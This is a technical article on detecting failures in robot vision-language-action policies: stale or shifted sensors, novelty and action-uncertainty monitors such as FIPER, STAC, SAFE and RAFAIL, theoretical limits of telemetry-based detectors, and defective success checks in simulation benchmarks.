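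The commands gave little early warning. For the first 20 steps (one second) after the wrist camera froze, the arm's commanded direction was almost identical to that in normal episodes. After 50 steps, the two directions were essentially unrelated. Speed limits would have caught some of these failures later on. In one set of simulated tasks, a frozen wrist camera made both models fail every episode. At least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 82% of GR00T's episodes, but in only 38% of π0.5's.

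Comparing each image with the last is a first check that takes little computation. Sensor noise makes successive images from a real camera differ slightly, so exact copies are suspicious. Yu and colleagues' method, ActFovea, also uses the joint readings to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image and how it should move, then compares this with what the image shows. A still image is suspicious if the joints are turning, though it is normal when the arm is at rest.

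In 2,000 simulated episodes with both cameras frozen, ActFovea detected the fault every time and stopped the robot after an average of two more actions. Without a disturbance, the task success rate stayed at about 93%, so false alarms can rarely have caused a task to fail. The simple stopping rule scored zero on the frozen-camera test, although it held the robot still on 96.55% of requests for new actions. Yu and colleagues counted an episode as safe only if the robot reached a final stopped state, which exaggerates the difference between the two methods. They also froze both cameras together, so the result may not carry over to the single-camera faults that Suh and colleagues studied.

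### Clocks that disagree

Timestamps from two computers are comparable only if their clocks agree. If the camera's clock is 150 ms ahead, an image that is 200 ms old appears to be 50 ms old and passes the staleness check.

The same error can mix data from different moments. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the robot combines the measurements from each sensor that have the closest timestamps. If the camera's clock were 150 ms ahead, each image would be paired with joint readings taken 150 ms later. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 7.5 cm in that time. Yu and colleagues' delay test deliberately created this kind of mismatch, and π0 lost 16 percentage points.

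Two programs can estimate the difference between their clocks by exchanging messages and measuring the round-trip time. A physical test also covers delays inside the camera. The arm moves suddenly, and the operator compares when the joint readings change with when the movement appears in the images.

### A camera or robot base that has moved

After someone knocks a camera, it keeps sending sharp, recent images from the wrong angle. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* that a 5° turn shifts the target by 21 pixels in a 256-pixel-wide image. A mobile robot that parks 5 cm from its usual place causes a similar error. It still reports its hand position relative to its base, so its telemetry looks the same, but every object is now 5 cm from its usual position relative to the base.

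Standard tests can hide the second fault. The LIBERO benchmark gives the hand's position relative to the room, so a simulated robot still receives correct coordinates after its base has moved. Real robots have no such reference. Li and colleagues had to change the benchmark's coordinates to make the fault appear.

Li and colleagues' software calculates from the joint angles where each part of the arm should be and compares this with a depth image. A mismatch means that the camera or the base has moved, and a reference image of the empty workspace shows which. Because a base cannot rise off the floor, the software rejects any result in which the base appears to have risen by more than 2 cm or tilted by more than 2°. They use the estimated shift to correct the policy's inputs, which raised success on a real arm by 36.7 percentage points after such shifts. An operator could use the same estimate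 to raise an alarm.

How much a shift matters depends on the policy. In Zhang, Jin and colleagues' *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), 14 policies lost between 13 and 50 percentage points when the simulator moved the camera or added image noise in the middle of a task. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), the cameras stayed in place and only the position data supplied to the policy was wrong. Random errors with a standard deviation of 50 mm and 5° reduced average success in simulation by 2.18 points, from 52.56% to 50.38%. An alarm for every error of that size would interrupt many episodes that would have succeeded.

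### Wrong units and commands without effect

A software update can change the meaning of a number without changing its format. Suppose the policy sends 0.5 radians, about 29°, to a controller that now expects degrees. The joint moves by half a degree, which is well within its limits. If the update also changes the joint readings to degrees, the commanded and measured values agree. Swapping the values for two joints with similar ranges can also pass a range check.

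To catch these errors, the operator can move one joint at a time by a known angle after each update and measure the result with an external camera. *Reflective VLA* (2026) simulates related faults by changing the camera's geometry or the robot's calibration at the start of an episode. The paper notes that such changes are hard to identify from a single image but can be inferred from the effects of earlier actions, so a check must include at least one movement and a measurement of its result.

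An acknowledged command may also have no physical effect, because the acknowledgement confirms only that the controller received the message. If a joint has locked, comparing its commanded and measured positions reveals the fault. If a gripper finger has come loose from its motor, the motor and its position sensor can behave normally while the finger does not move. Grip force, motor current or a camera aimed at the fingers can reveal this, but a success check that reads the commanded gripper value will miss it.

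Detecting a fault early helps a robot recover. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) locked a joint for a set number of steps and then restored it to normal. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed the task afterwards, because the arm had moved too far from any situation the policy could handle.

### What good timing shows

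Low latency, complete sequences and correct clocks show that recent images reach the policy and that its commands reach the robot, but not whether those commands suit the task. Zhang and colleagues varied how often policies received a new image, and at every setting the policies did worse when the scene changed during the task.

In Wen and colleagues' tests, GR00T N1.7 succeeded in about 97% of episodes with the standard arrangement of objects. When they changed the starting position of an almost stationary target, the model's success rate fell to 52% for the basket and 56% for the plate. Latency was zero in all of these episodes, so a latency alarm could not have separated the failures from the successes.

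## Novelty and uncertainty scores from inside the policy

A policy can fail because it cannot handle the scene, even when its images are recent and its connections work. To detect such failures, several research groups calculate scores from the policy's internal values or proposed actions. Some scores measure how unfamiliar the current image is, while others measure how widely the proposed actions vary or how inconsistent successive plans are. Another approach trains a small network, called a probe, to recognise internal values that preceded or accompanied past failures.

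### Measuring novelty

Random network distillation measures novelty by the gap between the outputs of two small neural networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, so it turns each input into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. Engineers train the second, the predictor, to reproduce these numbers on inputs from successful episodes. The gap is small for inputs similar to the training data and usually larger for very different ones, because the predictor wasn't trained to match the target on them.

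FIPER, a monitor from Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, uses this gap as its first score:

novelty at time *t* = ‖*f*(*O*ₜ) − *g*(*O*ₜ)‖

Here *O*ₜ is the observation, *g* the target and *f* the predictor. Both networks use the policy's own image encoder, so the score depends more on the features the policy extracts than on raw pixels. FIPER adds up the scores over a short window of recent steps, because policies can often handle one strange image but rarely a long series of them. The training data consists of 50 successful episodes for each simulated task and 10 for each real one.

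*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares nine scores in a framework called FAIL-Detect, which sets alarm thresholds from successful runs alone. The paper's own score, logpZO, uses a model trained to convert observations from successful runs into random noise with a known distribution. An unfamiliar observation produces an improbable noise value, and the score is the squared length of that value. The paper found that learned scores were generally more accurate than scores calculated directly from the actions, such as smoothness.

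Novelty scores can flag successful episodes and miss failed ones. Xu and colleagues argue that failed episodes lie outside the training data because demonstrations consist of successes. But a successful episode can also lie outside the training data, and the images from a failed episode can look much like those from a successful one.

### Measuring the spread of proposed actions

Many policies generate actions partly at random, so the same image can lead to different plans. To compute its second score, FIPER samples a batch of action chunks at each planning step and measures how scattered they are.

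The variance of the proposals would be a poor measure. Suppose a policy makes ten proposals for getting past an obstacle. Five put the gripper 10 cm to the left and five put it 10 cm to the right. Their standard deviation is 10 cm, even though both routes are fine. If the ten proposals are instead spread evenly from 9 cm left to 9 cm right, several hit the obstacle, but the standard deviation is only 5.7 cm.

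Entropy ranks these two cases correctly. If *p*ᵢ is the share of proposals that fall into bin *i*, then:

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

With bins 2 cm wide, the first case fills two bins equally, giving an entropy of 0.69, and the second fills ten equally, giving 2.30. FIPER sums the entropy over the future time steps in the chunk. If all ten proposals fall in the same bin at every step, the sum is zero, even if they all lead to the wrong box.

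This score needs no training, but it needs successful episodes to set its threshold. It also takes computing time. A VLA can take 1.5 to 2.2 times as long to respond when it generates ten plans instead of one, according to tests of π0 and π0-FAST in Gu, Ju and colleagues' *SAFE* (2025). The experiments on latency showed that slower responses can cause failures.

### Requiring both signs at once

FIPER raises an alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds at the same time. Römer and colleagues argue that a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and that its proposals may briefly diverge in a successful episode, but that failures tend to show both signs together. They tested this on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). The table shows averages over the five tasks.

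| Rule | Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Both scores high | Varies over the episode, no guarantee | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores high | Varies over the episode, conformal | 72% | 16% |
| Either score high | Constant, conformal | 93% | 57% |
| Either score high | Varies over the episode, no guarantee | 100% | 95% |

Requiring both signs greatly reduces false alarms, but a 35% rate is still high for a working fleet. With 9,800 successful episodes a day, it would mean 3,430 false alarms. The result with 91% recall also comes from a threshold without the conformal guarantee on false alarms. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that worked best across the same five tasks, so results on a new task would probably be somewhat worse.

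### Harmless novelty and failures in familiar scenes

Agia tested novelty scores on a simulated task in which two mobile robots close a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of episodes with familiar boxes and in 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The first two scores in the table measure how far the features of the current image are from those in successful runs. One score takes the features from the policy's own image encoder, and the other takes them from CLIP, a general-purpose image model.

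| Score | Familiar boxes: recall | Familiar boxes: false alarms | Unfamiliar boxes: recall | Unfamiliar boxes: false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novelty, policy's encoder | 25% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Novelty, CLIP | 100% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| STAC | 100% | 6% | 99% | 7% |

Both novelty scores raised an alarm in every episode with an unfamiliar box, including those in which the robots closed it. The scores detected the change in the box but didn't measure whether the policy could handle it. An operator who introduced a new type of packaging would get an alarm every time, and would probably switch the monitor off.

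With familiar boxes, the score from the policy's encoder missed three quarters of the failures, though this figure is rough because there were few failures in this condition. The score misses failures because, if a policy succeeds nine times out of ten from the same starting scene, that scene is equally novel in all ten episodes. The score can reveal the failure only after the failure has changed the image. If the robot's hand hides the mistake, or the mistake looks much like normal work, the score may never reveal it.

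FIPER's novelty score did better on average. Across the five tasks, it was higher in failed episodes with familiar scenes than in successful episodes with unfamiliar ones. But on PushT, the score alone raised its alarms after about 2% of the available time, and its balanced accuracy was 55%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successes without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%.

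### Scoring only the relations that matter

Harmless novelty often comes from parts of the scene that are irrelevant to the task. *RAFAIL* (Schneider, Welte and Rayyes, 2026) therefore measures novelty separately for pairs of relevant objects, such as a gripper and a cup or a cup and a bowl.

Before deployment, a vision-language model lists the relevant objects in images from successful demonstrations. It then compares short clips and ranks how important each pair of objects is at different stages of the task. While the gripper is approaching the cup, for example, the distance between them matters more than the position of the bowl. The robot's policy learns to estimate this importance and the progress of the task, so the large model is not needed during operation. A separate network turns the 3D points of each pair into a short list of numbers, and random network distillation measures how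 unusual those numbers are for the current stage. The monitor raises an alarm only when novelty is high and importance is above 0.5.

The team gave a UR10e arm 12 demonstrations for each of three tasks: putting an object in a bowl, setting a fallen cup upright and pouring a ball out of a cup. They then recorded 178 episodes, moving the objects and placing unrelated items in the background. The robot failed in 135 of them.

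| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| RAFAIL | 58.5% | 11.6% |
| RAFAIL without importance | 85.9% | 69.8% |
| RAFAIL applied to the whole scene | 40.7% | 53.5% |
| Spread of actions alone | 46.7% | 16.3% |
| Novelty of the observation alone | 56.3% | 48.8% |
| FIPER | 10.4% | 4.7% |

Looking at pairs of objects instead of the whole scene increased recall and reduced false alarms, which supports the main idea. The effect of the importance filter is more mixed. It reduced RAFAIL's false alarms from 30 to 5 but also reduced detected failures from 116 to 79, so it removed more correct alarms than false ones.

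RAFAIL did worst on the simplest task, putting an object in a bowl, where it detected 15 of 45 failures. A novelty score for the whole observation detected 24, with one false alarm in 13 successes. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that a small error in an object's position can look like normal variation in a successful episode. Focusing on relevant objects reduces false alarms from harmless novelty, but it doesn't help detect failures in which the relation between those objects looks familiar. RAFAIL may also miss contact forces that leave no visible trace, objects that the vision-language model left out, and failures that occur when the tracking software loses an object.

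RAFAIL raised no false alarms in the 13 successful episodes of this task, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate extends to about 25%. An operator running thousands of episodes a day needs far more successful test runs before relying on this result.

FIPER's low recall is surprising, given that Römer and colleagues reported 91%. One reason may be that ManiFlow, the policy in this test, does not compress its observation into a single list of numbers, so Schneider and colleagues had to combine many lists into one before measuring novelty. The table shows the result when they kept the largest value at each position across the lists. When they averaged the values instead, recall was 4.4%.

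Requiring both scores to be high also seems to have reduced detection. On the bowl task, novelty alone detected 53% of failures and the spread of actions alone detected 51%. If the two alarms had been independent, about 27% of failures would have triggered both at some point, but FIPER detected only 7%. The two scores must often have been high at different times or in different failures, which contradicts the assumption behind FIPER, at least for this policy and task.

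### Unstable plans and steady lack of progress

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* introduced the monitor Sentinel, which Agia's dissertation also describes. Sentinel divides failures into two categories. In erratic failures, which STAC is meant to detect, the policy keeps changing its plans. In the other, the policy sticks to its plans but makes no progress on the task. For example, the robot may stall, wander off or confidently put an object in the wrong place.

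Sentinel uses a vision-language model to detect failures of the second kind. At intervals, it sends the model the images recorded so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The time limit helps the model distinguish a slow robot from one that will not finish. The model reasons through the images step by step and outputs "ok" or "failure". In Agia's tests, GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision. Agia argues that this delay matters less when a robot is merely making no progress.

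GPT-4o needed the video to distinguish failures from successes in the box-closing task. When it received only a single image, it classified every episode as a failure. With the whole sequence, it detected 77% of failures and raised false alarms in 9% of successes.

Sentinel stops the robot if either STAC or the video judge raises an alarm. In the chair-pushing test, the video judge detected nine of the ten failures, and the two together detected all ten. There was one false alarm in ten successful runs. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 69% to 100% for recall and 0% to 45% for the false alarm rate. Across simulated and real tasks, Sentinel detected more than 97% of failures, and *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* reports an 18% gain over either detector alone.

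STAC may succeed partly because failed episodes last longer, which gives its running total more time to grow. Römer and colleagues compared this total with a sum over recent steps. They concluded that the running total detects failures mainly because of their length, and so detects them late.

STAC's score can also rise when the policy makes a good decision, such as choosing one of two safe routes. While a robot is approaching an obstacle, half of its possible plans may lead left and half right. Once it has moved slightly to the left, nearly all of them lead left. The two sets of plans differ, so the score rises. Römer and colleagues tested STAC on the PushT episodes from the original study and measured a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with more than 90% in Agia's evaluation. They had tuned the settings to reward early alarms, which probably explains some of the difference.

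Sentinel divides failures into two categories by whether the policy's plans are consistent. Its video judge checks for a lack of progress, so it can miss a robot that makes steady progress while doing damage, such as one that tears a bag open and then puts it neatly into a box. Agia acknowledges that the two categories may not be exhaustive and suggests adding or subdividing categories in future work.

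### Endless retries and default actions

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) looks for some steady failures without a video judge. It combines a simpler measure of disagreement between action chunks with a measure of novelty taken from the policy's last layer, just before the policy produces the actions.

The disagreement score uses one plan per step instead of a batch. It takes the average difference between the overlapping parts of two successive plans and divides it by a measure of how far the gripper is moving. A 1 cm difference therefore raises the score more during a slow insertion than during a fast reach. Smoothing the result over time keeps a single change of plan from triggering an alarm.

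The novelty score is a Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

distance = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

Here *x* is the current list of features, *μ* is their average in the data used to fine-tune the policy, and Σ is a matrix that describes how they vary together. With a single feature, the distance is the square of how many standard deviations the current value is from the average. If the average is 5 and the current value is 8, a standard deviation of 1 gives a distance of 9, and a standard deviation of 3 gives a distance of 1. Computing these statistics takes about an hour and requires the fine-tuning data, which a company that buys a finished policy may not have. Neither score needs failed episodes.

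The team tested two VLAs, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks, with roughly 80 episodes per policy and task. The novelty score tended to do better when a policy kept retrying the same action or fell back on "default" actions that did not suit the current scene. Successive plans can agree in both cases. For example, a robot that keeps closing its gripper beside a cup may make the same plan each time, but the policy's features may look unusual because demonstrations rarely include repeated failed grasps.

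The disagreement score did better than the novelty score when robots made fast, jerky movements. Seligmann and colleagues compared the two by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and 1 is perfect. Novelty scored 0.90 and disagreement 0.83 on a drawer task with X-VLA, while disagreement scored 0.99 and novelty 0.62 on a kitchen task with π0.5.

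VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score is too high, whereas FIPER requires both. This catches failures that show only one sign, but it also lets through false alarms from either score. On the kitchen task, the combination reached 0.74, much worse than disagreement alone. In a large simulated test, disagreement alone was also slightly more accurate on average for both VLAs, though the combination gave earlier warnings for X-VLA. An operator who knows which kind of failure is common in a task may do better with a single score.

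VLA-FAIL adds 1 to 3 ms to each response, so it can run on a robot in real time. Seligmann and colleagues say it can miss failures in which the features and actions are consistent, such as when the policy confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

### A probe trained on failures

The methods so far treat departures from normal behaviour as signs of failure. *SAFE* instead trains a probe on both successful and failed episodes. The probe reads the VLA's last-layer features and produces a failure score. In the simpler of its two versions, the score is:

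score at time *t* = *σ*(*g*(*e*₁)) + *σ*(*g*(*e*₂)) + … + *σ*(*g*(*e*ₜ))

Here *e* stands for the features at each planning step, *g* is a small neural network and *σ* converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. Training raises the scores for failed episodes and lowers them for successful ones. People only have to label each episode as a success or failure, without marking when a failure began. The second version uses a network with a memory of earlier steps.

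Gu and colleagues wanted the probe to work on tasks it hadn't been trained on, so they withheld some tasks from training and tested it in simulation on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. On the withheld tasks, the simpler probe had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. Results for individual combinations of policy and benchmark ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. Random network distillation averaged 0.66 and logpZO 0.71, even though Gu and colleagues had adapted both to learn from failures as well.

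A VLA's confidence in its own output was a much weaker signal. OpenVLA and π0-FAST produce actions as a series of tokens, each with a probability. Four scores based on these probabilities had average AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.62 on the withheld tasks.

The probe can detect some failures in which the robot continues its task without reacting to a mistake. In two simulated examples, OpenVLA and π0 missed an object but still went on to make the placing movement, and the failure score rose above its threshold. Gu and colleagues also tested a real Franka arm, collecting 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, and the simpler probe again did best.

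But the simpler probe's score is a running total, so some of its AUROC may reflect the length of failed episodes. The version with a memory, whose score stays between 0 and 1, had almost the same average AUROC, 0.77. Length could still affect that result, because a network with a memory can learn to track elapsed time.

Collecting failures is also expensive, and some are too dangerous to produce deliberately. A probe depends on a particular model's features, so even a routine policy update may make it unreliable.

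### Why a high AUROC may not carry over to new episodes

Mahato and Ren (2026) found that blocking part of OpenVLA's view reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 on matched runs, but only 0.689 when the camera shook. It gave an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed episode.

The 0.972 does not predict performance on new episodes, because matched runs share much of their set-up, and a probe can do well on them by using features that happen to correlate with failure in that set-up. Occlusion is one such feature. In a test with equal numbers of clear and occluded episodes and these success rates, a program that detected only occlusion, and used no information about the robot's actions, would have an AUROC of 0.71. Its AUROC would be 0.5 if no episodes were occluded.

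OpenVLA fails in 43% of undisturbed episodes, so some of the 3.32 warnings may be correct. But an operator who gets several warnings in a typical episode can't use them to decide which episodes need attention. To estimate how a probe will perform in service, a team has to fix the probe's threshold and then test the probe on new episodes with the variety of scenes, lighting and camera positions the robot will encounter.

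### Confident failures in familiar scenes

Suppose the packing robot in Erlangen reaches into its bin and picks up two bags that are stuck together. The bin looks the same as usual, so the novelty score is low. The policy's proposals all lead to the same box, so their entropy is low too. Each new plan continues the previous one, so STAC's score barely rises. If the policy's encoder does not distinguish two stuck bags from one, its last-layer features may also be normal. The robot then puts both bags into the box, and none of these scores is a reason to stop it.

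A probe trained on similar failures might detect the second bag, but only if the policy's features for two bags differ from those for one. A video judge has a better chance if a camera shows both bags clearly, though it can still be wrong.

Published tests probably underestimate this problem. Agia, Römer, Schneider and their colleagues all produced failures by changing the size or position of objects, or by adding unfamiliar ones. Such changes create the kind of novelty that many of these monitors detect. A robot that does the same job in the same work-cell every day encounters fewer strange scenes, so a larger share of its failures may occur in familiar ways. To find out how many of those familiar failures a monitor misses, the operator has to collect failures from ordinary work and calculate recall for them separately.

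## Failures that the robot records as successes

A robot pushes a peg into a socket, opens its gripper and sets its success flag. The peg looks seated but has stopped just short of its final position, so the flag is wrong. Because the arm moved almost exactly as it does in a successful episode, nothing in the record gives anyone a reason to check. Bedi (2026) uses a peg like this as an example of a false success in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, a study of how often joint data or a camera image can be used to correct the flag.

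False successes can do more damage than failures that the robot reports, because the robot carries on as if the step were complete. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested this in systems where a vision-language model gives a vision-language-action model (VLA) one command at a time and a success detector determines when to move on. Random detector errors did no harm at a rate of 10%. At 30% and 50%, false successes reduced performance drastically, while wrongly reported failures had a moderate effect. These errors were independent, so the next check usually corrected a wrongly reported failure, but a real detector may make the same error many times in a row.

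False successes also affect later training and monitoring. Developers who train a new policy on recorded successes teach it to imitate the false ones too, and operators who calculate alarm thresholds from recorded successes include the false ones in the calculation.

### A limit on every telemetry-based detector

How many failures a monitor can detect depends on how much the telemetry of failed episodes differs from that of successful ones. The total variation distance measures this difference. Any set of possible records, such as all those in which the arm stalls, has one probability among failures and another among successes. The total variation distance is the largest gap between these two probabilities for any set. It is 0 if failures and successes produce the same records equally often, and 1 if they have no records in common.

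For any detector that reads only telemetry, recall minus false-alarm rate cannot exceed this distance. To prove this, let *A* be the set of records that trigger an alarm, and let *F* and *S* give the probability of a set of records among failures and successes:

recall − false-alarm rate = *F*(*A*) − *S*(*A*)

*F*(*A*) − *S*(*A*) ≤ largest *F*(*B*) − *S*(*B*) for any set *B* = total variation distance

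The second line holds because *A* is one of the possible sets *B*. If a detector decides partly at random, its result is an average over several such sets, so the limit still applies.

The argument holds whatever the records contain. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies the same limit to programs that try to recognise AI-written text. The best possible detector reaches the limit at one of its thresholds because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024) uses the lemma to show that the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 1 minus the total variation distance.

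Suppose that a robot's telemetry can take only three forms:

| Record | Share of failures | Share of successes | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal | 60% | 90% | −30 points |
| Slow | 30% | 9% | +21 points |
| Stalled | 10% | 1% | +9 points |

An alarm for slow and stalled episodes has a recall of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. No other alarm rule would give a gap between the two rates larger than these 30 points, so the distance is 0.30. At 90% recall, the false-alarm rate would therefore be at least 60%. It would actually be 85%, because catching more failures requires raising alarms on normal records, which are more common among successes than among failures.

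An additional sensor can increase the difference between the records of failures and successes, but further analysis of the same records cannot, because any score calculated from a record contains at most the information in that record. If 30% of failures produce exactly the same telemetry as successes, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag only 5% of those failures. Even if it detects every other failure, its recall cannot exceed 71.5%.

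Real checks can fall far short of the limit, missing failures even when the records contain clear evidence of them. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied programs that AI agents had written, including the programs' runtime checks. When the team changed the rules of the video game Seaquest, the checks written by the coding agent Codex missed 52% of the resulting failures. A simple rule that compared the number of successes in the same records with the usual number missed only 7%.

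### A cube and a peg

Bedi measured how much can be learned from joint data in two simulated tasks with the two-armed ALOHA robot, which had to pass a cube from one arm to the other or insert a peg into a socket. A script controlled the arms. Bedi shifted and turned the objects slightly and varied their friction, so that some episodes failed for physical reasons. A simple check on the joint data determined the success flag, and the simulator supplied the true outcome.

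The study kept only episodes with a success flag, 500 for each task. Of these, 238 cube transfers and 159 peg insertions had failed. These rates are high because of the deliberate disturbances and the loose check, so they do not indicate how common false successes are on working robots.

One detector used 39 numbers summarising how fast the 12 arm joints moved, such as each joint's peak speed. The other used three numbers from the final camera image: the object's horizontal position, vertical position and visible area. Bedi trained both on episodes with known outcomes and tested them on 150 other episodes per task.

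| Task | Detector | Recall | False-alarm rate | Recall minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cube transfer | Joint data | 97.2% | 2.5% | 0.95 |
| Cube transfer | Camera image | 98.6% | 1.3% | 0.97 |
| Peg insertion | Joint data | 64.6% | 18.6% | 0.46 |
| Peg insertion | Camera image | 93.8% | 1.0% | 0.93 |

For the peg, the percentages correspond to 31 detected failures out of 48, so the 95% confidence interval for recall from joint data is about 50% to 77%. Even with that uncertainty, the camera was clearly better. Adding force data to the joint data made no measurable difference.

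Bedi calls the joint-data figures optimistic upper bounds on what a real robot would achieve. In the transfer task, the failures changed the load on the arm, which affected how the joints moved. Bedi therefore considers them ordinary execution failures that a loose check had mislabelled. In the insertion task, the script steered towards the peg's true position, so the joint movements revealed where the peg had started, which was related to whether the insertion would succeed. A learned policy has to estimate the position from images, so its movements might contain less of this information.

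The load may not explain all of the transfer result either. Joint speeds already differed between successful and failed attempts in the first 100 time steps, when the arm was probably still reaching for the cube. If the script also steered towards the cube's exact position, the detector may have learned which starting positions usually lead to failure.

A better detector might achieve a larger gap in the same simulation, so the measured 0.46 is an estimated lower bound on the total variation distance.

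### What sensor noise would hide

The simulated joint sensors had no noise. In the first 100 steps of cube transfer, one speed feature averaged 0.8598 in true successes and 0.8608 in false successes. The difference was only 0.001, but it equaled 0.99 standard deviations because the feature hardly varied within each group.

If a feature has a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, and the averages are *d* standard deviations apart, then:

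total variation distance = 2Φ(*d*/2) − 1

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With *d* = 0.99, the distance is about 0.38. The best threshold is halfway between the averages and gives 69% recall and a 31% false-alarm rate.

Now suppose the sensor adds noise with ten times the original standard deviation, which is still only about 1.2% of the feature's value. The total standard deviation becomes √(1² + 10²) ≈ 10.05 times the original, so *d* falls to 0.0985 and the distance to about 0.04. Recall would be 52% and the false-alarm rate 48%, barely better than chance.

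Bedi's detector could achieve a gap of 0.95 because it combined 39 features. If *n* features are independent and each gives a separation of *d*, their combined separation is *d*√*n*. Without noise, 39 such features would separate the groups almost perfectly. With the noise described above, the combined separation would be at most 0.24, and probably lower, because the joints of an arm move together and the features overlap.

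It is still uncertain how much of the signal would remain on a real robot, because Bedi did not repeat the test with noise. Averaging over 100 time steps would reduce random errors in individual readings. In the next 100 steps, the averages were 0.2002 and 0.1929, a difference of almost 4%, although Bedi describes the differences as about one part in a thousand. The same absolute noise would reduce the distance for that feature from 0.38 to 0.23.

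The camera results come from equally favourable conditions. The detector located the object by its colour in clean, simulated images. Shadows, reflections or a hand in front of the object would make detection harder.

### How success checks go wrong

Many false successes come from the rule that sets the success flag. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines these rules in three simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. Its tool, SimAudit, uses a language model to describe separately what a task's instruction requires and what the code accepts as success. The model then suggests situations in which the two would differ, recreates them in the simulator and runs the original code. Another model, which never sees the code, judges from images of the scene whether the robot completed the task.

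SimAudit tried 568 situations across 142 tasks, and the code gave the predicted verdict in 183. After the image review and the removal of duplicates, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained. Two people checked all 61 and agreed that each was a defect. The benchmarks may contain further defects that the model did not predict.

Of the 61 defects, 40 produced false successes, and the other 21 led to the rejection of episodes in which the robot had followed the instruction. Song and colleagues assigned each defect to one of five causes.

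| Cause | Example | False successes | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Missing condition | The task is to shake a bottle, but lifting it 3 cm is enough | 17 | 0 |
| Proxy signal | The code reads the gripper command instead of the position of the fingers | 10 | 6 |
| Loose geometry | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 10 | 0 |
| Transient success | A stack of blocks counts as finished while it is toppling | 3 | 0 |
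| Unstated requirement | The task is to pick up two bottles, but they must also be at the centre of the table | 0 | 15 |

In one RoboTwin 2.0 task, the robot has to place an object on a stand. The code checks that the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and that both grippers have received a command to open. It does not check the object's height or whether it touches the stand. SimAudit had the robot hold a computer mouse above the stand and then sent the open command. On the next simulation step, before the fingers had moved, the code recorded a success and ended the episode with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

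The gripper command can also make the code record a success as a failure. RoboTwin 2.0 counts a gripper as open only if the command is above 0.8. In another task, the robot had put a cup on its coaster and withdrawn its arm, but the code kept reporting failure because the command was 0.7.

Song and colleagues took ten episodes in which RoboTwin 2.0 had recorded a success while the robot still held the object, and let them continue. When the open command stayed on, the object ended up in the right place every time. A policy that stopped when the success was recorded would have left the task unfinished, but its record would have been identical because the records end too early to show the difference.

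The team then repaired the checks and scored released policies with both versions. On all 50 RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, the repaired checks rejected between 3.3% and 10.2% of each policy's recorded successes. On some RoboDojo tasks, they instead accepted up to 13% of a policy's recorded failures. The team tested RoboDojo and RoboCasa365 only on tasks with known defects, so those results don't represent either benchmark as a whole.

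The number of defects of a given type does not show how many false successes they cause. Transient successes accounted for only 3 of the 61 defects, but for 50 of the 175 recorded successes that the repaired RoboTwin 2.0 checks rejected. The number of false successes also depended on the policy. On the bell-pressing task, π0.5 lost all its recorded successes because its gripper had stopped above the bell and the simulator reported contact across gaps of up to 2 cm. Another policy, LingBot-VA, kept all its successes on the same task. An operator therefore cannot assume that a flag with few errors for one policy will have few errors for another.

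### From benchmark code to real robots

The error rates above do not apply to real robots, where success flags work differently. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, notes that checks based on exact object positions work only in simulation. It also finds that papers report a check's error rate far less often than the success rates that depend on it.

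The causes, especially the use of proxy signals, are more likely to carry over. For example, if a plastic bag clings to an open finger, a flag based on the gripper command still records a release.

The packing robot in Erlangen could record false successes for other reasons. If its flag tested only whether the bag was inside the outline of the box, it would miss a bag that stuck up above the product, which is also a failure. If the flag tested height immediately after the arm pressed the bag flat, it could record a success even though the plastic sprang up again once the arm withdrew.

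Song and colleagues repaired the checks so that they measure whether the fingers press on the object, test only what the instruction requires, and record a success only after the conditions have held for one second. A real robot could wait in the same way before it checks the result. Measuring contact is harder, because finger position and motor current may show whether a gripper holds a rigid object but change very little when it holds a thin bag.

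Developers should also test a check on failed attempts. They often confirm only that it accepts an expert's demonstration, which cannot show whether it also accepts failures. Wan and colleagues describe a similar gap in Code-as-Monitor, a system in which a model writes checks for a robot. The system tests whether the generated code runs but not whether its conditions match the task.

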